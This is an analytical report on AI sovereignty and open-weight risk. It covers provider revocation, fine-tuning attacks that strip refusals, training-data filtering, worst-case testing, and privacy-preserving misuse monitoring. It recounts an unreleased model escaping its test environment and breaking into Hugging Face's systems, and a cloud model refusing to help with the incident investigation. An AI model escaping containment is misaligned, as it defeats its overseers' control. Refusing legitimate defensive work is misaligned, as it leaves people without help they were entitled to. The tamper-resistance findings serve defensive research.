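They waited longer for Mythos 5. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government on which international partners could use the restricted model. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, got access only in September, three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

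Revocation is one of the most useful safeguards a provider has, but the control that lets Anthropic ban a hacker also let the US government shut out every law-abiding customer in Europe, without accusing any of them of anything. Better identity checks would not have helped those customers. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, only foreigners would have lost access. The order would then have done less harm to the United States, which might make a future government more willing to issue one.

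Self-hosting protects customers from justified shutdowns as well as unjustified ones. If the jailbreak had been as bad as officials feared, switching the model off worldwide within hours would have been an excellent response, and nobody could have done it if thousands of customers had held the weights.

How much a customer should pay for this protection depends on how much harm an outage would do. A marketing agency that loses its best model for 18 days can use the second-best, but an army has to consider that the outage might come during a dispute with the United States, when it needs the model most.

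### Authority over use

Refusals are a particular problem for security teams, because their work closely resembles an attack. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, calls the resulting disadvantage a "safety penalty". If the model won't explain an exploit or unscramble a piece of malware, an analyst has to do it by hand, perhaps while the intruder is still inside the network. Criminals can avoid this problem by choosing a model that rarely refuses or by removing the refusals from an open-weight one.

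Talos's main example comes from July 2026. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model with its guardrails removed when the model escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. Hugging Face asked its usual cloud model to help investigate, but the model refused. Hugging Face then got the analysis from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, but the switch delayed its response. Talos points out that hosting such models is Hugging Face's business; most organisations couldn't have switched at short notice.

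From this Talos concludes that defenders need operational sovereignty, by which it means the final say over what their AI may do. It does not want to abolish safeguards. It wants the organisation that uses the model to set them, so that a policy change in Silicon Valley can't break a security team's workflow overnight. Talos suggests several ways to get there:

- A team can run a model on its own hardware, or on a private cloud instance.
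- It can rent machines from a hosting company that lets customers bring their own model and adds no refusals.
- It can keep using a frontier cloud model and automatically send any refused request to a smaller, unrestricted model that it controls.
- Organisations in one industry can pay for a shared model and govern it together.

Talos advises teams to start by counting how often their model refuses. This is sensible because a team that meets one refusal a month probably needs a fallback rather than a data centre. The Hugging Face case also supports having a fallback more than abandoning hosted models, since Hugging Face was reasonably satisfied with its cloud model until the emergency. The emergency began with a powerful model running without guardrails, so it is a poor argument for removing them.

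A serious argument for leaving the provider in charge is that a customer's security team, though it knows its own work better than any provider does, can't see what a model is doing for other customers or how the pieces of an attack fit together across accounts. Wang (2026), in *Final Authority in AI Governance*, partly agrees, noting that providers often learn first what a model can do and how it fails, and can act before a dangerous ability spreads. But providers usually don't know a customer's contracts, local regulations or internal approvals. Wang worries about "authority without consequence", in which a provider decides whether a customer may do something but the customer bears the consequences of a bad decision.

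Wang therefore proposes that providers should limit what models can do, while the organisation that bears the consequences should decide whether a particular action goes ahead. Wang finds some support for this in official frameworks. Guidance from the US standards agency NIST leaves each organisation to apply its own risk tolerance. The EU's AI Act puts more duties on providers, but also requires organisations that deploy high-risk systems to monitor them and keep logs.

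This division makes sense when a bank decides whether an AI agent may move the bank's own money. It makes much less sense for misuse, because most of the victims are outsiders. If a thief uses the bank's API key to attack 30 other companies, those companies bear most of the consequences, and the bank may not notice. Talos has the same difficulty, since honest penetration testers and attackers posing as them would both like to set their own safeguards.

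Customers have a good claim to decide about risks to themselves but a weak one when the risks fall on strangers, so someone other than the customer has to watch for risks to strangers. That need not be the provider, but at present the provider is usually the only outsider with the relevant records. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the G7 leaders that democratic governments, not AI companies, should make the rules. That doesn't settle which government should make them, and in June one government's rules bound customers in every other country.

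Anthropic's answer is to give selected organisations access to Mythos without handing over its weights. Before the June order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organisations, were using it to look for vulnerabilities in their systems, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* (2026). This gives defenders most of what Talos wants, but they depend on Anthropic to admit them and on the US government not to object.

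### Control of the model

A customer that has tested a model carefully would want to keep using that version, and having its own copy of the weights would let it do so. Providers update the models they host, sometimes without much notice, and Talos warns that behaviour can then drift in subtle ways. An organisation that has spent months checking how a provider's model summarises medical records would have to repeat some of that work after each change. A provider could promise by contract to keep a version unchanged, but only until it wants to retire that version.

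Auditing gives customers a more limited reason to self-host. An organisation that must later explain a decision needs a record of what the model did, which policy applied and who approved the action, and it can keep that record while using an API. It needs the weights only if the auditor wants to rerun the same model, examine its internal workings or test how further training would change it.

Language is a better reason. In December 2023, Singapore's government announced a S$70 million national programme to build language models for Southeast Asia, where many languages have far less text to train on than English or Chinese. The programme's SEA-LION models are open-weight and cover languages such as Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese. AI Singapore, the national body that develops them, trained its first small models from scratch, but it made many later versions by further training open-weight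 models from Google, Meta and Alibaba on regional languages.

Building on another company's weights is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. It also gives Singapore real control over the copies it has, because the companies that released them can't take them back. But Singapore has much less control over where better models will come from, since its next version will be only as good as the best model a foreign company is willing to release.

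### The EU's proposed rules for public buyers

The EU wants to use public purchasing to reduce its dependence. Under the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, member states would have to assess which public services need protection from foreign interference, and how much. Public bodies would then buy cloud services that auditors have checked against the right level. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* sets out the four levels:

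| Level | What the cloud service must show |
|---|---|
| 1 | Its infrastructure is in the EU |
| 2 | It is independent of countries outside the EU |
| 3 | It meets EU criteria for ownership, control and personnel |
| 4 | It has full transparency and control over its supply chain, with no interference from outside the EU |

Defence falls in the strictest level. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must both agree to the proposal before it becomes law. Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026) reported that lawmakers were still working on Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies in November.

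Level 1 mainly requires data centres in the EU, which American companies already have. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) therefore goes too far in presenting the levels as standards that no US provider can legally meet because of the CLOUD Act. Irion (2026), writing with Zuzanna Warso of the group Open Future, estimates in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* that about 70% of public-sector activities would stay at level 1. Even level 2 would leave room for sovereign clouds that involve the big American companies. Level 3 generally excludes foreign control, but it has an exception for "associated" countries, and the Commission could add to these later. Irion and Warso expect the law to preserve the status quo more than change it.

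Other critics think the proposal goes too far. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that several organisations, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. The law firm CMS calls tests of ownership and jurisdiction a blunt and arguably ineffective way to deal with sovereignty risks. This criticism is fair for confidentiality, because a good technical design can keep data from a foreign company. It is less convincing for continuity. Commerce could order Anthropic to shut off its models because Anthropic is an American company, and no technical feature of the cloud would have changed that.

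Any scheme that rates only the cloud therefore misses the risk that the model will be withdrawn. Level 4 requires control of the whole supply chain, which would presumably rule out a European cloud that passed requests on to Anthropic's API. But most public bodies won't be buying at level 4, so they will have to ask separately who can withdraw the model.

### What local hosting still depends on

A government that hosts a model domestically still needs foreign chips. The EU proposal would assess a cloud service's dependence on foreign software but explicitly excludes hardware. Irion and Warso criticise this exclusion because hardware and software are so closely connected. The EU also plans to support its own chip industry, but Raconteur notes that this will take years, while European developers are short of computing power now. Rules that push public bodies towards certified European clouds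 could worsen the shortage if those clouds can't match the large American ones.

The legal doubts about the June order would not help a buyer of chips either, because shipping physical goods abroad is plainly an export. But losing access to new chips causes harm much more slowly than losing access to an API. Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours. A customer cut off from new chips can normally keep running the ones it has, and will feel the loss gradually as machines fail or better models outgrow them. Losing updates falls somewhere in between. A model with no new patches works as well as before at first, but attackers keep finding new ways around its defences, and its knowledge goes out of date.

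Support is easy to overlook because cloud providers handle it out of their customers' sight. Talos warns that buying accelerators can take months and that few security teams employ people who know how to run a large model. A customer that hires a foreign vendor to run the model is still left with some of the dependence it wanted to remove, because the vendor's engineers may need access to the machines and may later stop providing support.

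A self-hosted model may also be weaker. Talos thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. Kimi K2.7's success with the exploit from the Amazon report is only weak evidence for this, because Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 also succeeded. Governments still act as though there is a gap. G7 leaders spent part of a summit seeking access to American models, which they probably wouldn't have done if free downloadable models were just as good, and ENISA still wanted Mythos 5 in September.

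For many customers, it therefore makes sense to use a provider's hosted model for most work and keep a weaker one on their own machines for secrets and emergencies. They would have to set up the weaker model in advance. The June order came without warning and lasted 18 days, and getting the chips can take much longer than that.

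## Which safeguards remain when the customer holds the weights

A customer with its own readable copy of a model can keep working through an outage like the one in June, because the provider can't reach the copy. Most of the provider's safeguards fail for the same reason. Makers of sealed appliances try to keep the weights unreadable even on the customer's premises, but a customer with an ordinary licence or a public download can read and change the weights.

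### The five functions after the handover

A provider that licenses weights to a ministry checks identity only once, and the ministry then decides who can log in. If the provider releases the weights publicly, it doesn't check identity at all.

Screening becomes optional when the customer holds the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who runs the model can trivially disable a classifier supplied with it. A ministry can still use a classifier to guard against some of its own staff, but outsiders can't rely on it to protect them from the ministry.

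The provider also loses the records it needs to link requests to one another. If the Chinese espionage group that Anthropic caught had run a model on its own machines, only the group would have had those records. A ministry that hosts its own model can link its users' requests, but it can't compare them with activity at other organisations.

Developers can still patch a self-hosted model, but the patch only helps customers who choose to install it. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do that with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of its two open-weight models, which people download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI could publish an improved version, but an attacker who had found a useful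 flaw would keep the old one.

The provider needs a ministry's cooperation or a court order to revoke the ministry's copy of the weights. After a public release, thousands of unknown people have the file, so the provider has no one to serve with an order.

| Safeguard | One vetted customer holds the weights | Anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Provider checks the organisation once; the organisation checks its staff | None, unless the user rents a hosted copy |
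| Screening | Works while the customer leaves it on | Works while the user leaves it on |
| Linking | Customer can link its own users' activity | A hosting company can link its own clients' activity; otherwise nobody can |
| Patching | Customer chooses whether to install updates | Each user chooses |
| Revocation | By contract or court order | None for existing copies |
| Refusals | Last until someone trains them away | Last until someone trains them away and shares the result |
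| Gaps in the model's knowledge | Last until someone fills them by further training | Last until someone fills them by further training |

### Refusals

Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning costs very little compared with building the model. Thousands of open-weight text models with their original safeguards removed already exist, many of them on Hugging Face, so an attacker may not have to do any training. Hundreds of these models are versions of OpenAI's open-weight models, according to *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel.

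*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, searching through 40 settings for each combination of model and attack. A grader scored how fully each tampered model helped with harmful requests, from 0 to 1. The study counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning, because a model that complies but has lost much of its ability is of little use to a criminal. At least one attack scored above 0.74 on every model.

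Five of the 21 models had extra training meant to make their safeguards survive an attacker's changes. Some of these defences simulate such changes during training and teach the model to keep refusing anyway. Others disrupt the internal processing that leads to harmful answers. None of the five models withstood the full set of attacks.

Earlier papers on such defences were often much more optimistic, partly because the developers of the defences chose the attacks. Many reported that their models could withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, where each step is a small adjustment of the weights based on a batch of examples. When other researchers attack the same kinds of defence, the best last only several hundred steps. A provider should therefore be sceptical of any tamper-resistant model that only its developers have attacked.

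Refusals can also disappear by accident. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) warns that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens them and that standard tests often miss the change. This matters for honest customers because adapting the model to their own documents is one of the main reasons to want the weights. A ministry that fine-tunes a model on its archives should retest the refusals afterwards.

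The usual explanation for this is that safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model and mostly changes whether the model uses it. Some researchers have therefore tried to keep models from learning it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models from scratch after removing text related to biological weapons. They first searched each document for terms from a list of biological keywords, and over 90% of documents contained too few to need further review. A small classifier then decided which of the rest to remove, except in the strictest version, where the researchers removed all of them, about 8% of the documents. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

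Each model had 6.9 billion weights, about 1/400 as many as Kimi K3. O'Brien and colleagues tested them on questions that are close to bioweapons research but fairly harmless in themselves. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one, and no better than chance on a version of the test that didn't let them compare multiple-choice options. On unrelated subjects, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

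The researchers then attacked their own models by training them on relevant scientific papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words). The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, but it quickly undid the main rival defence, circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's processing of dangerous material.

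Each attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, so a lack of computing power would stop very few attackers. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would have more trouble finding good training material. The dataset and test questions they used cost over $200,000 to make, and a dataset on real weapons would require rarer expertise. This is plausible, but nobody knows how good the material has to be for an attack to work.

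Even after filtering, a model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped defend against this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. This weakness is less serious if the attacker could have understood the passage without the model.

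Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training can be useful even for a hosted model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep that knowledge in a separate database and give trusted users access to it. A virology laboratory could then use the database while everyone else used the model without it. With self-hosting, the provider would lose control of any database it handed over with the weights.

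#### Newer results from 2026

Removing whole documents from the training data is crude, since one dangerous paragraph may be part of a useful article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead. They tried to keep models from learning medicine, as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge, because their models were too small to do anything dangerous. With token filtering, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion weights, was as weak at medicine as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering.

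Both methods worked better on larger models, which is encouraging because the models that worry people are far larger than the ones tested. The token-filtered model scored around chance on two medical exams, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Rathi and Radford could also still train it to refuse medical questions, although some earlier researchers had feared that a model needs to understand a dangerous subject to refuse to discuss it.

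Once an attacker has the weights, how quickly a filtered model can learn the missing material matters most. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much medical text a filtered model must be trained on to predict the words of medical papers as well as an unfiltered one. They also tested combining filtering with a method called suppression. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step on medical text in the opposite direction, which made the model slightly worse at medicine.

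| Defence | Tokens needed to undo it, 113 million weights | Tokens needed to undo it, about 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Document filtering, then unlearning after training | 170,000 | 150,000 |
| Token filtering | 160,000 | 230,000 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 390,000 | 2,090,000 |

At the larger size, suppression made an attack take 20 times as long as it did with document filtering alone, and it barely reduced general performance. Unlearning, which tries to remove the knowledge from a finished model, added little. But an attacker could easily manage the two million tokens required, which is about as much text as 15 long books, or 0.01% of the model's training data.

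Document filtering looks far weaker here than in *Deep Ignorance*, where it held up against 300 million tokens. Differences between the tests probably explain much of the gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers just by picking up their vocabulary and style, whereas *Deep Ignorance* tested knowledge of particular facts. Token filtering also looks weaker than the 7,000-fold figure suggests, since an attacker needed only about twice as much text as against document filtering. None of these numbers measures the general strength of a defence.

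All of these methods except unlearning have to be applied during training. If a ministry asks for the weights of an existing model that learned virology from unfiltered data, the provider would have to train another model to supply a filtered version. OpenAI filtered some biology out of the training data for its open-weight models, roughly halving the amount of text in several biology datasets. The models still did about as well on biology tests as a comparable model trained without the same cuts. A half-size dataset still contains a lot of biology, so this result is stronger evidence that filtering has to be thorough than that it can't work.

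### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

O'Brien and colleagues distinguish knowledge from propensities, such as a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests. They suspect that filtering training data works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It has not worked well for toxic language. Models trained on filtered text were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones, and a few examples in the prompt could bring the toxic behaviour back.

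The details of making a particular pathogen more dangerous are very rare and precise, so a provider can filter them out and still sell a model that is useful to almost everyone except some biologists. Removing coding knowledge would ruin the product, because much of what an attacker needs to know about software is also what a programmer needs to fix it. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between offensive hacking and defensive security as an open problem for filtering.

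Even a filter that removed every article about hacking from the training data might not achieve much, because an attacker can usually put the target program's source code in the prompt. That code contains the flaw the attacker wants to find, and filtered models can still use information in the prompt. A model that is good at reading code may find the flaw without having read about a similar one. A would-be bioterrorist, by contrast, can't supply missing laboratory experience in a prompt.

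A provider that licenses its weights can reduce the risk of biological misuse if it plans ahead. It has no comparable method for cyberattacks, the most widespread misuse so far, but it can assess how severe they might become before it releases the weights to anyone.

### Testing the worst case before release

Developers used to test an open-weight model by asking it harmful questions and counting refusals. Those counts are little help in predicting what happens after someone trains the model to stop refusing. OpenAI therefore tried to make the larger of its open-weight models as dangerous as it could before releasing them in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe the tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The team assumed an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars of computing power who could retrain the model but couldn't build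 a similar one from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to 0% without hurting its other abilities. They then gave it expert biology material and trained it to use a web browser. It improved a lot on biology tasks, partly because it no longer refused, but still fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It also did worse than o3, OpenAI's leading hosted model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests.

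That comparison mattered because OpenAI had rated o3 below its "High" risk level. A model reaches "High" in biology if it can meaningfully help novices create a known biological threat. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the results and agreed that the retrained model didn't reach "High" in biology or cybersecurity.

Training on 264 hacking puzzles barely changed the model's cybersecurity skills. On simulated company networks, neither the retrained model nor o3 completed a single attack without hints. The retrained model mostly failed for ordinary reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too early. These results were reassuring in 2025, but they also meant that any general progress on long tasks would probably make models better at hacking too.

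Wallace and colleagues admit they may have underestimated the worst case. They had no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws to train on, and they used fairly simple tools. Attackers can keep improving the training data and the tools after the release. The test was still much better than counting refusals, and it would be just as useful before a private sale because it estimates what a thief could do with the model.

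Other developers have no obligation to run tests like OpenAI's. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests. They also object that OpenAI judged its own release by its own standards, and that it used existing models as a baseline, which shifts as new models come out.

### The marginal-risk argument

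OpenAI relied heavily on that comparison. On most of its biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already did about as well as OpenAI's, so the company concluded that releasing its model would add little risk. Under this marginal-risk argument, withholding a model prevents only the harm that people couldn't already cause with existing tools. Anthropic's scale for jailbreaks rests on similar reasoning.

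The argument is sound for a single release if the comparison is fair. Comparing an open model with a hosted one that monitors its users is less fair, because criminals can't use the hosted model's abilities as freely. OpenAI's comparison with o3 shows that the retrained model was no more capable than a model OpenAI already considered safe enough to host. The comparison with other open models is better evidence of what the release added.

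Small increases in capability can still add up across releases. On outside biology tests, OpenAI's retrained model scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Ten successive releases with similar gains would add 30 to 50 points, though each developer could truthfully say it had added only a little. Wallace and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend judging the absolute risk as well.

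How much a release adds depends on the gap between open and closed models. Casper and colleagues put the gap at 6 to 12 months, citing estimates from 2024 and 2025. It now seems to be smaller, at least for hacking. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026. Zhipu released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, about four months later, in August, according to *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026). Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, judges that GLM-5.3 reached the same level of cybersecurity skill as Mythos.

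With a gap of four months, another open model as good as GLM-5.3 would add very little. The weights of a model well ahead of GLM-5.3 would add a lot, but mainly until the next open model caught up. The second case applies to providers that license their best weights to customers, even if they trust every customer.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, draws a more permissive conclusion in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (July 2026). Saxe argues that attackers can already get nearly as much from open models without any safety training as from hosted models, and are unlikely to rely much on hosted models that are monitored. Defenders outnumber attackers and have more computing power, so Saxe wants defenders to get the best hosted models, with monitoring, and American companies to release more open weights.

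API monitoring is still worth having because enough attackers use hosted models. In the campaigns that Anthropic uncovered, hackers went to the trouble of stealing API keys to use Claude, though they may have cared more about the free computing power than the model's quality.

Saxe's argument about defenders is stronger. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a letter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, makes the same point about the Hugging Face break-in, which an open model helped to investigate. A fair estimate of marginal risk has to subtract such benefits. Wallace and colleagues didn't try to test for them, which is harder than testing for the dangers.

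#### Lambert's reconsideration

Lambert has long thought that people exaggerate the dangers of open models. In April, Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* acknowledged that Mythos was a harder case than earlier scares, because the risk to computer systems was real and present. In early October, Lambert went further, writing that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights. GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month, and there was little public evidence that much had changed.

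A rush of critical vulnerabilities then appeared in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the claim but admitted to being nervous about it. Lambert now doubts that "fine" is the right word for a period in which the software industry will have to change how it works, at great expense, and gives more credit to the safety researchers who had predicted instability rather than disaster.

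Lambert's best argument is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to make a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. But a criminal would still have to get people to visit the site, and Firefox's developers can fix the flaw once they know about it.

The claim about April is weaker, because defenders were better prepared by the time GLM-5.3 arrived. Selected organisations had been using Mythos for months to find and fix their own vulnerabilities. Software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, according to Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. If criminals had got the same abilities in April, many of those flaws would still have been unpatched. GLM-5.3 may therefore have had mild effects in its first weeks partly because Mythos was kept closed.

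### Attacks with open models

When Martin's article appeared on 22 September, nobody had seen a rise in attacks comparable to the rise in patches. Two months later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents. The attackers used software that security professionals had developed to test defences, and AI agents did much of the work. The most prominent of these tools at the time was Artex.

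The NCSC said the attackers combined such tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A provider can act against resellers with better identity checks and linking, but it can do nothing about somebody running an open model at home. There seems to be no public figure for how many of the attacks used each, and one would be hard to produce. Providers can count only the misuse they detect on their own services, and nobody keeps a central record of what people do with downloaded models. The traces on a victim's network may not show which model the attacker used.

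The timing fits the release of GLM-5.3 in August, but it also fits the spread of the hacking tools. The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses were new and that the tools gave attackers no ability they would otherwise have lacked. AI mainly made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. This supports the marginal-risk argument about what a skilled attacker can do, but organisations with poor security now face many more attacks.

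This is evidence that criminals misuse open models, and it weakens the case that perfect safeguards on every hosted model would stop misuse. It does not show how much of the harm done with open models would have happened anyway through resold access. It also doesn't cover governments and firms that host models for their own use, since an attacker can download the same open model instead of stealing a ministry's copy.

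### A ministry's copy and a public release

A ministry with a private licence is a much smaller risk than a public release. If a provider publishes its weights, it has to assume that the worst person who wants them will get them. If it licenses them to a ministry, most of the users are civil servants or soldiers with names, managers and security clearances. The ministry can keep logs and punish staff who misuse the model. The main dangers to outsiders are that somebody steals the weights or that an insider copies them or uses them for something the ministry would never approve. (Whether the ministry's own policies are acceptable is a different question.)

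Someone with access to the weights can easily copy them. If each of Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights takes up one byte, the model is 2.8 terabytes and fits on a portable drive. Running it takes dozens of expensive chips, which puts it out of reach of many petty criminals, but a foreign intelligence service could use it secretly for years. If a thief published the weights, the privately licensed model would become publicly available.

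The risk of theft rises with the number of customers who hold the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each customer has a 1% chance per year of having the weights stolen, and that these thefts are independent. With 50 customers, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40%. If open models catch up to the provider's model after four months, only a theft in that time gives attackers a real lead, and the chance of at least one is about 15%. A provider that would trust one well-defended ministry with the weights therefore has good reason to hesitate before giving them to 50 customers.

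A provider could also reduce the risk by licensing last year's model once open models have caught up with it, because a thief would then gain very little. Customers would get a weaker model, though perhaps no weaker than the open one they would otherwise use. Özcan and colleagues propose something similar for public releases, with stricter conditions for more advanced models. They also suggest releasing some weights only to verified users for approved purposes.

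For a vetted customer, lasting safeguards matter more than removable ones. Refusals and classifiers may restrain a bored employee, but they won't hinder a thief for long. Gaps in the model's knowledge remain in a stolen copy, and a thief would need both time and expertise to fill them. Most ministries could do without detailed virology, so they would lose little by using a model trained without it. A military cyber unit is harder to supply safely because it wants the same skills a thief would.

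## Monitoring without the provider keeping the customer's data

Many customers would leave the weights with the provider if they could keep their conversations private. A bank that uses a model to review contracts, for example, doesn't need to retrain it, but must tell its regulator who can read the contracts. In 2026 the two largest American providers each designed a way to monitor such customers without storing their conversations.

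### The 30-day rule

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the first Claude models that customers could not use under zero data retention (ZDR) agreements. Anthropic left existing agreements in force for older models. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* explains that a request to either new model returns an error if it comes from a workspace (a part of a customer's account with its own API keys) that has retention turned off. An administrator can turn on 30-day retention for that workspace and keep ZDR in the others.

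Anthropic wanted the records because some attacks are visible only across many requests. In an August risk report, quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, it called the rule essential but predicted that it would be unpopular and would pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Anthropic's willingness to annoy its best customers is decent evidence that it believed what it said.

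Customers of Amazon Bedrock, a service from Amazon's cloud division AWS that offers other companies' models, were particularly upset. Many had chosen Bedrock because it kept their data from the models' developers. According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), anyone who wanted Fable 5 at launch had to choose a setting that sent prompts and answers to Anthropic, where staff could review flagged ones. Regulated firms would have had to amend contracts, add Anthropic to their lists of companies that handle personal data, and check the legal basis for each use.

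American law also requires healthcare organisations to sign a specific agreement with any company that handles patient data for them, and some had one with AWS but not with Anthropic. A German user called the rule a deal breaker. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, pointed out that the retained data could be obtained through American legal requests. Farris also complained that the setting went live at the same minute as the models, with no warning to security teams.

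AWS has since changed part of this. Its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS stores the retained conversations itself, that any human reviewers are its own, and that it doesn't share the data with the model's developer. Bedrock customers therefore no longer have to trust a second company, but AWS still keeps their conversations for up to 30 days.

Microsoft offered Claude models to its cloud customers but restricted its own staff's use of the new ones, apparently because it found the terms hard to accept.

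Anthropic relented at the start of September, about three weeks after the risk report. It announced a replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), and let eligible customers use Fable 5, its strongest public model, under ordinary ZDR until EFS was ready. The exemption covered only customers' own internal business applications. It lasted nearly three months, during which these customers could use the model without the monitoring that Anthropic had just called essential.

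Thieves steal API keys even from respectable companies, and Anthropic had used that fact to argue for monitoring those companies. It therefore can't easily defend the exemption by saying that the exempt customers were respectable. Commercial pressure probably explains the exemption better than any new evidence about the risk.

The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else. It also covers Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November.

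### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including members of a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. Eight of the group's members worked out with Anthropic who should hold the data and the encryption keys, what automated systems could see, and when a person could look. With all its options switched on, EFS works like this:

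1. An employee or an AI agent sends a request. The model runs on the provider's or cloud company's machines as usual, and the ordinary classifiers can still block the request.
2. The system saves the prompt and answer in the customer's own cloud account, encrypted with a key that the customer manages. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy after the transfer.
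3. Automated systems analyse a rolling window of these records, so that new conversations enter the analysis as old ones leave it. They look for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for signs that someone has stolen a password or key. They can also pick up an AI agent that is exceeding its user's instructions.
4. If the systems find a worrying pattern, they create a report called a Safety Case and send it to the customer. It contains no prompts or answers, so a company can feed it into the software that collects its other security alerts.
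5. The customer's own reviewers look up the conversations in their storage and decide what to do.

Customers have to keep the records for 30 days, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* (2026). Zero data retention therefore applies only to the provider. A bank that used to discard its prompts now has a month's worth of them in one place and has to protect them from hackers.

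The customer's key protects the stored records from anyone who copies the files but isn't permitted to use the key. The monitoring software can still read the records, because it has to decrypt the conversations to analyse them. So the customer has to trust that only automated systems read the text and that those systems pass on nothing except the Safety Case.

On Bedrock and the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data stays in its cloud. Customers therefore don't have to trust Anthropic with their conversations. This may not satisfy Europeans who worry about American warrants, because their records would still be in an American company's cloud, where that company's software could read them.

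EFS began to reach customers on 23 November 2026 and is in public beta. It works on Anthropic's own platform, AWS and Google Cloud, with Microsoft's cloud to follow. Customers must be eligible, and Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* warns that applying doesn't guarantee access. Bedrock customers have little time to get access, because AWS plans to end their temporary ZDR on 31 December, about five weeks after the beta opened, and then to keep all their Fable conversations for up to 30 days.

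### Private Safety Processing

OpenAI had announced its own design, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August, while Anthropic was still defending the 30-day rule. OpenAI's earlier checks for ZDR customers looked at each interaction separately, so they could miss an attack spread over several conversations.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes two ways to store the conversations that PSP compares. ZDR customers keep them on infrastructure they control. OpenAI is also developing an option to store them itself, encrypted with a key that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. In both cases, automated systems look for patterns across related interactions.

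The main difference from EFS is that when the systems find something, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives a short signal that gives only the category and severity of the activity. OpenAI can use the signal to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't read the conversations, even the flagged ones. A customer who thinks OpenAI has made a mistake can investigate with its own records and choose which to share in an appeal.

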